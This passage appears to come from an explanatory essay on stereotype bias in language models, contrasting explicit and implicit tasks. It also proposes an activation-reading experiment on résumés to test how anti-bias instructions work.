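The task can matter more than whether a bias is explicit or implicit. Kumar and colleagues found that when GPT-5.4-mini had to choose between two named groups for a role, which is an explicit task, it gave the stereotyped answer every time it answered. When it completed sentences about the same groups, which is an implicit task, it gave the stereotyped answer 57% of the time. This is the opposite of the paper's summary, in which models resist stereotypes on explicit tasks and reproduce them on implicit ones. GPT-5.4-mini did, however,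 refuse more of the explicit questions (23% compared with 2%).

### Watching an instruction work

A researcher could test these explanations together by reading a model's activations with the instruction in the prompt. Versions of the same résumé could state the candidate's race, signal it through a name or college, or leave it out. If caution depends on recognising race, the instruction should work best on the cues that project most strongly onto the race direction. If the instruction closes the gap between groups without changing that projection, the model is still representing race and compensating for it elsewhere, which makes it more likely to overcorrect or undercorrect.

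In a similar exploratory analysis, Karvonen and Marks looked for features related to race and gender in models that seemed unbiased with short prompts. The models with more of these features tended to show more bias once the prompt included company text, but there were too few models to be sure. Their attempts to predict which instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.
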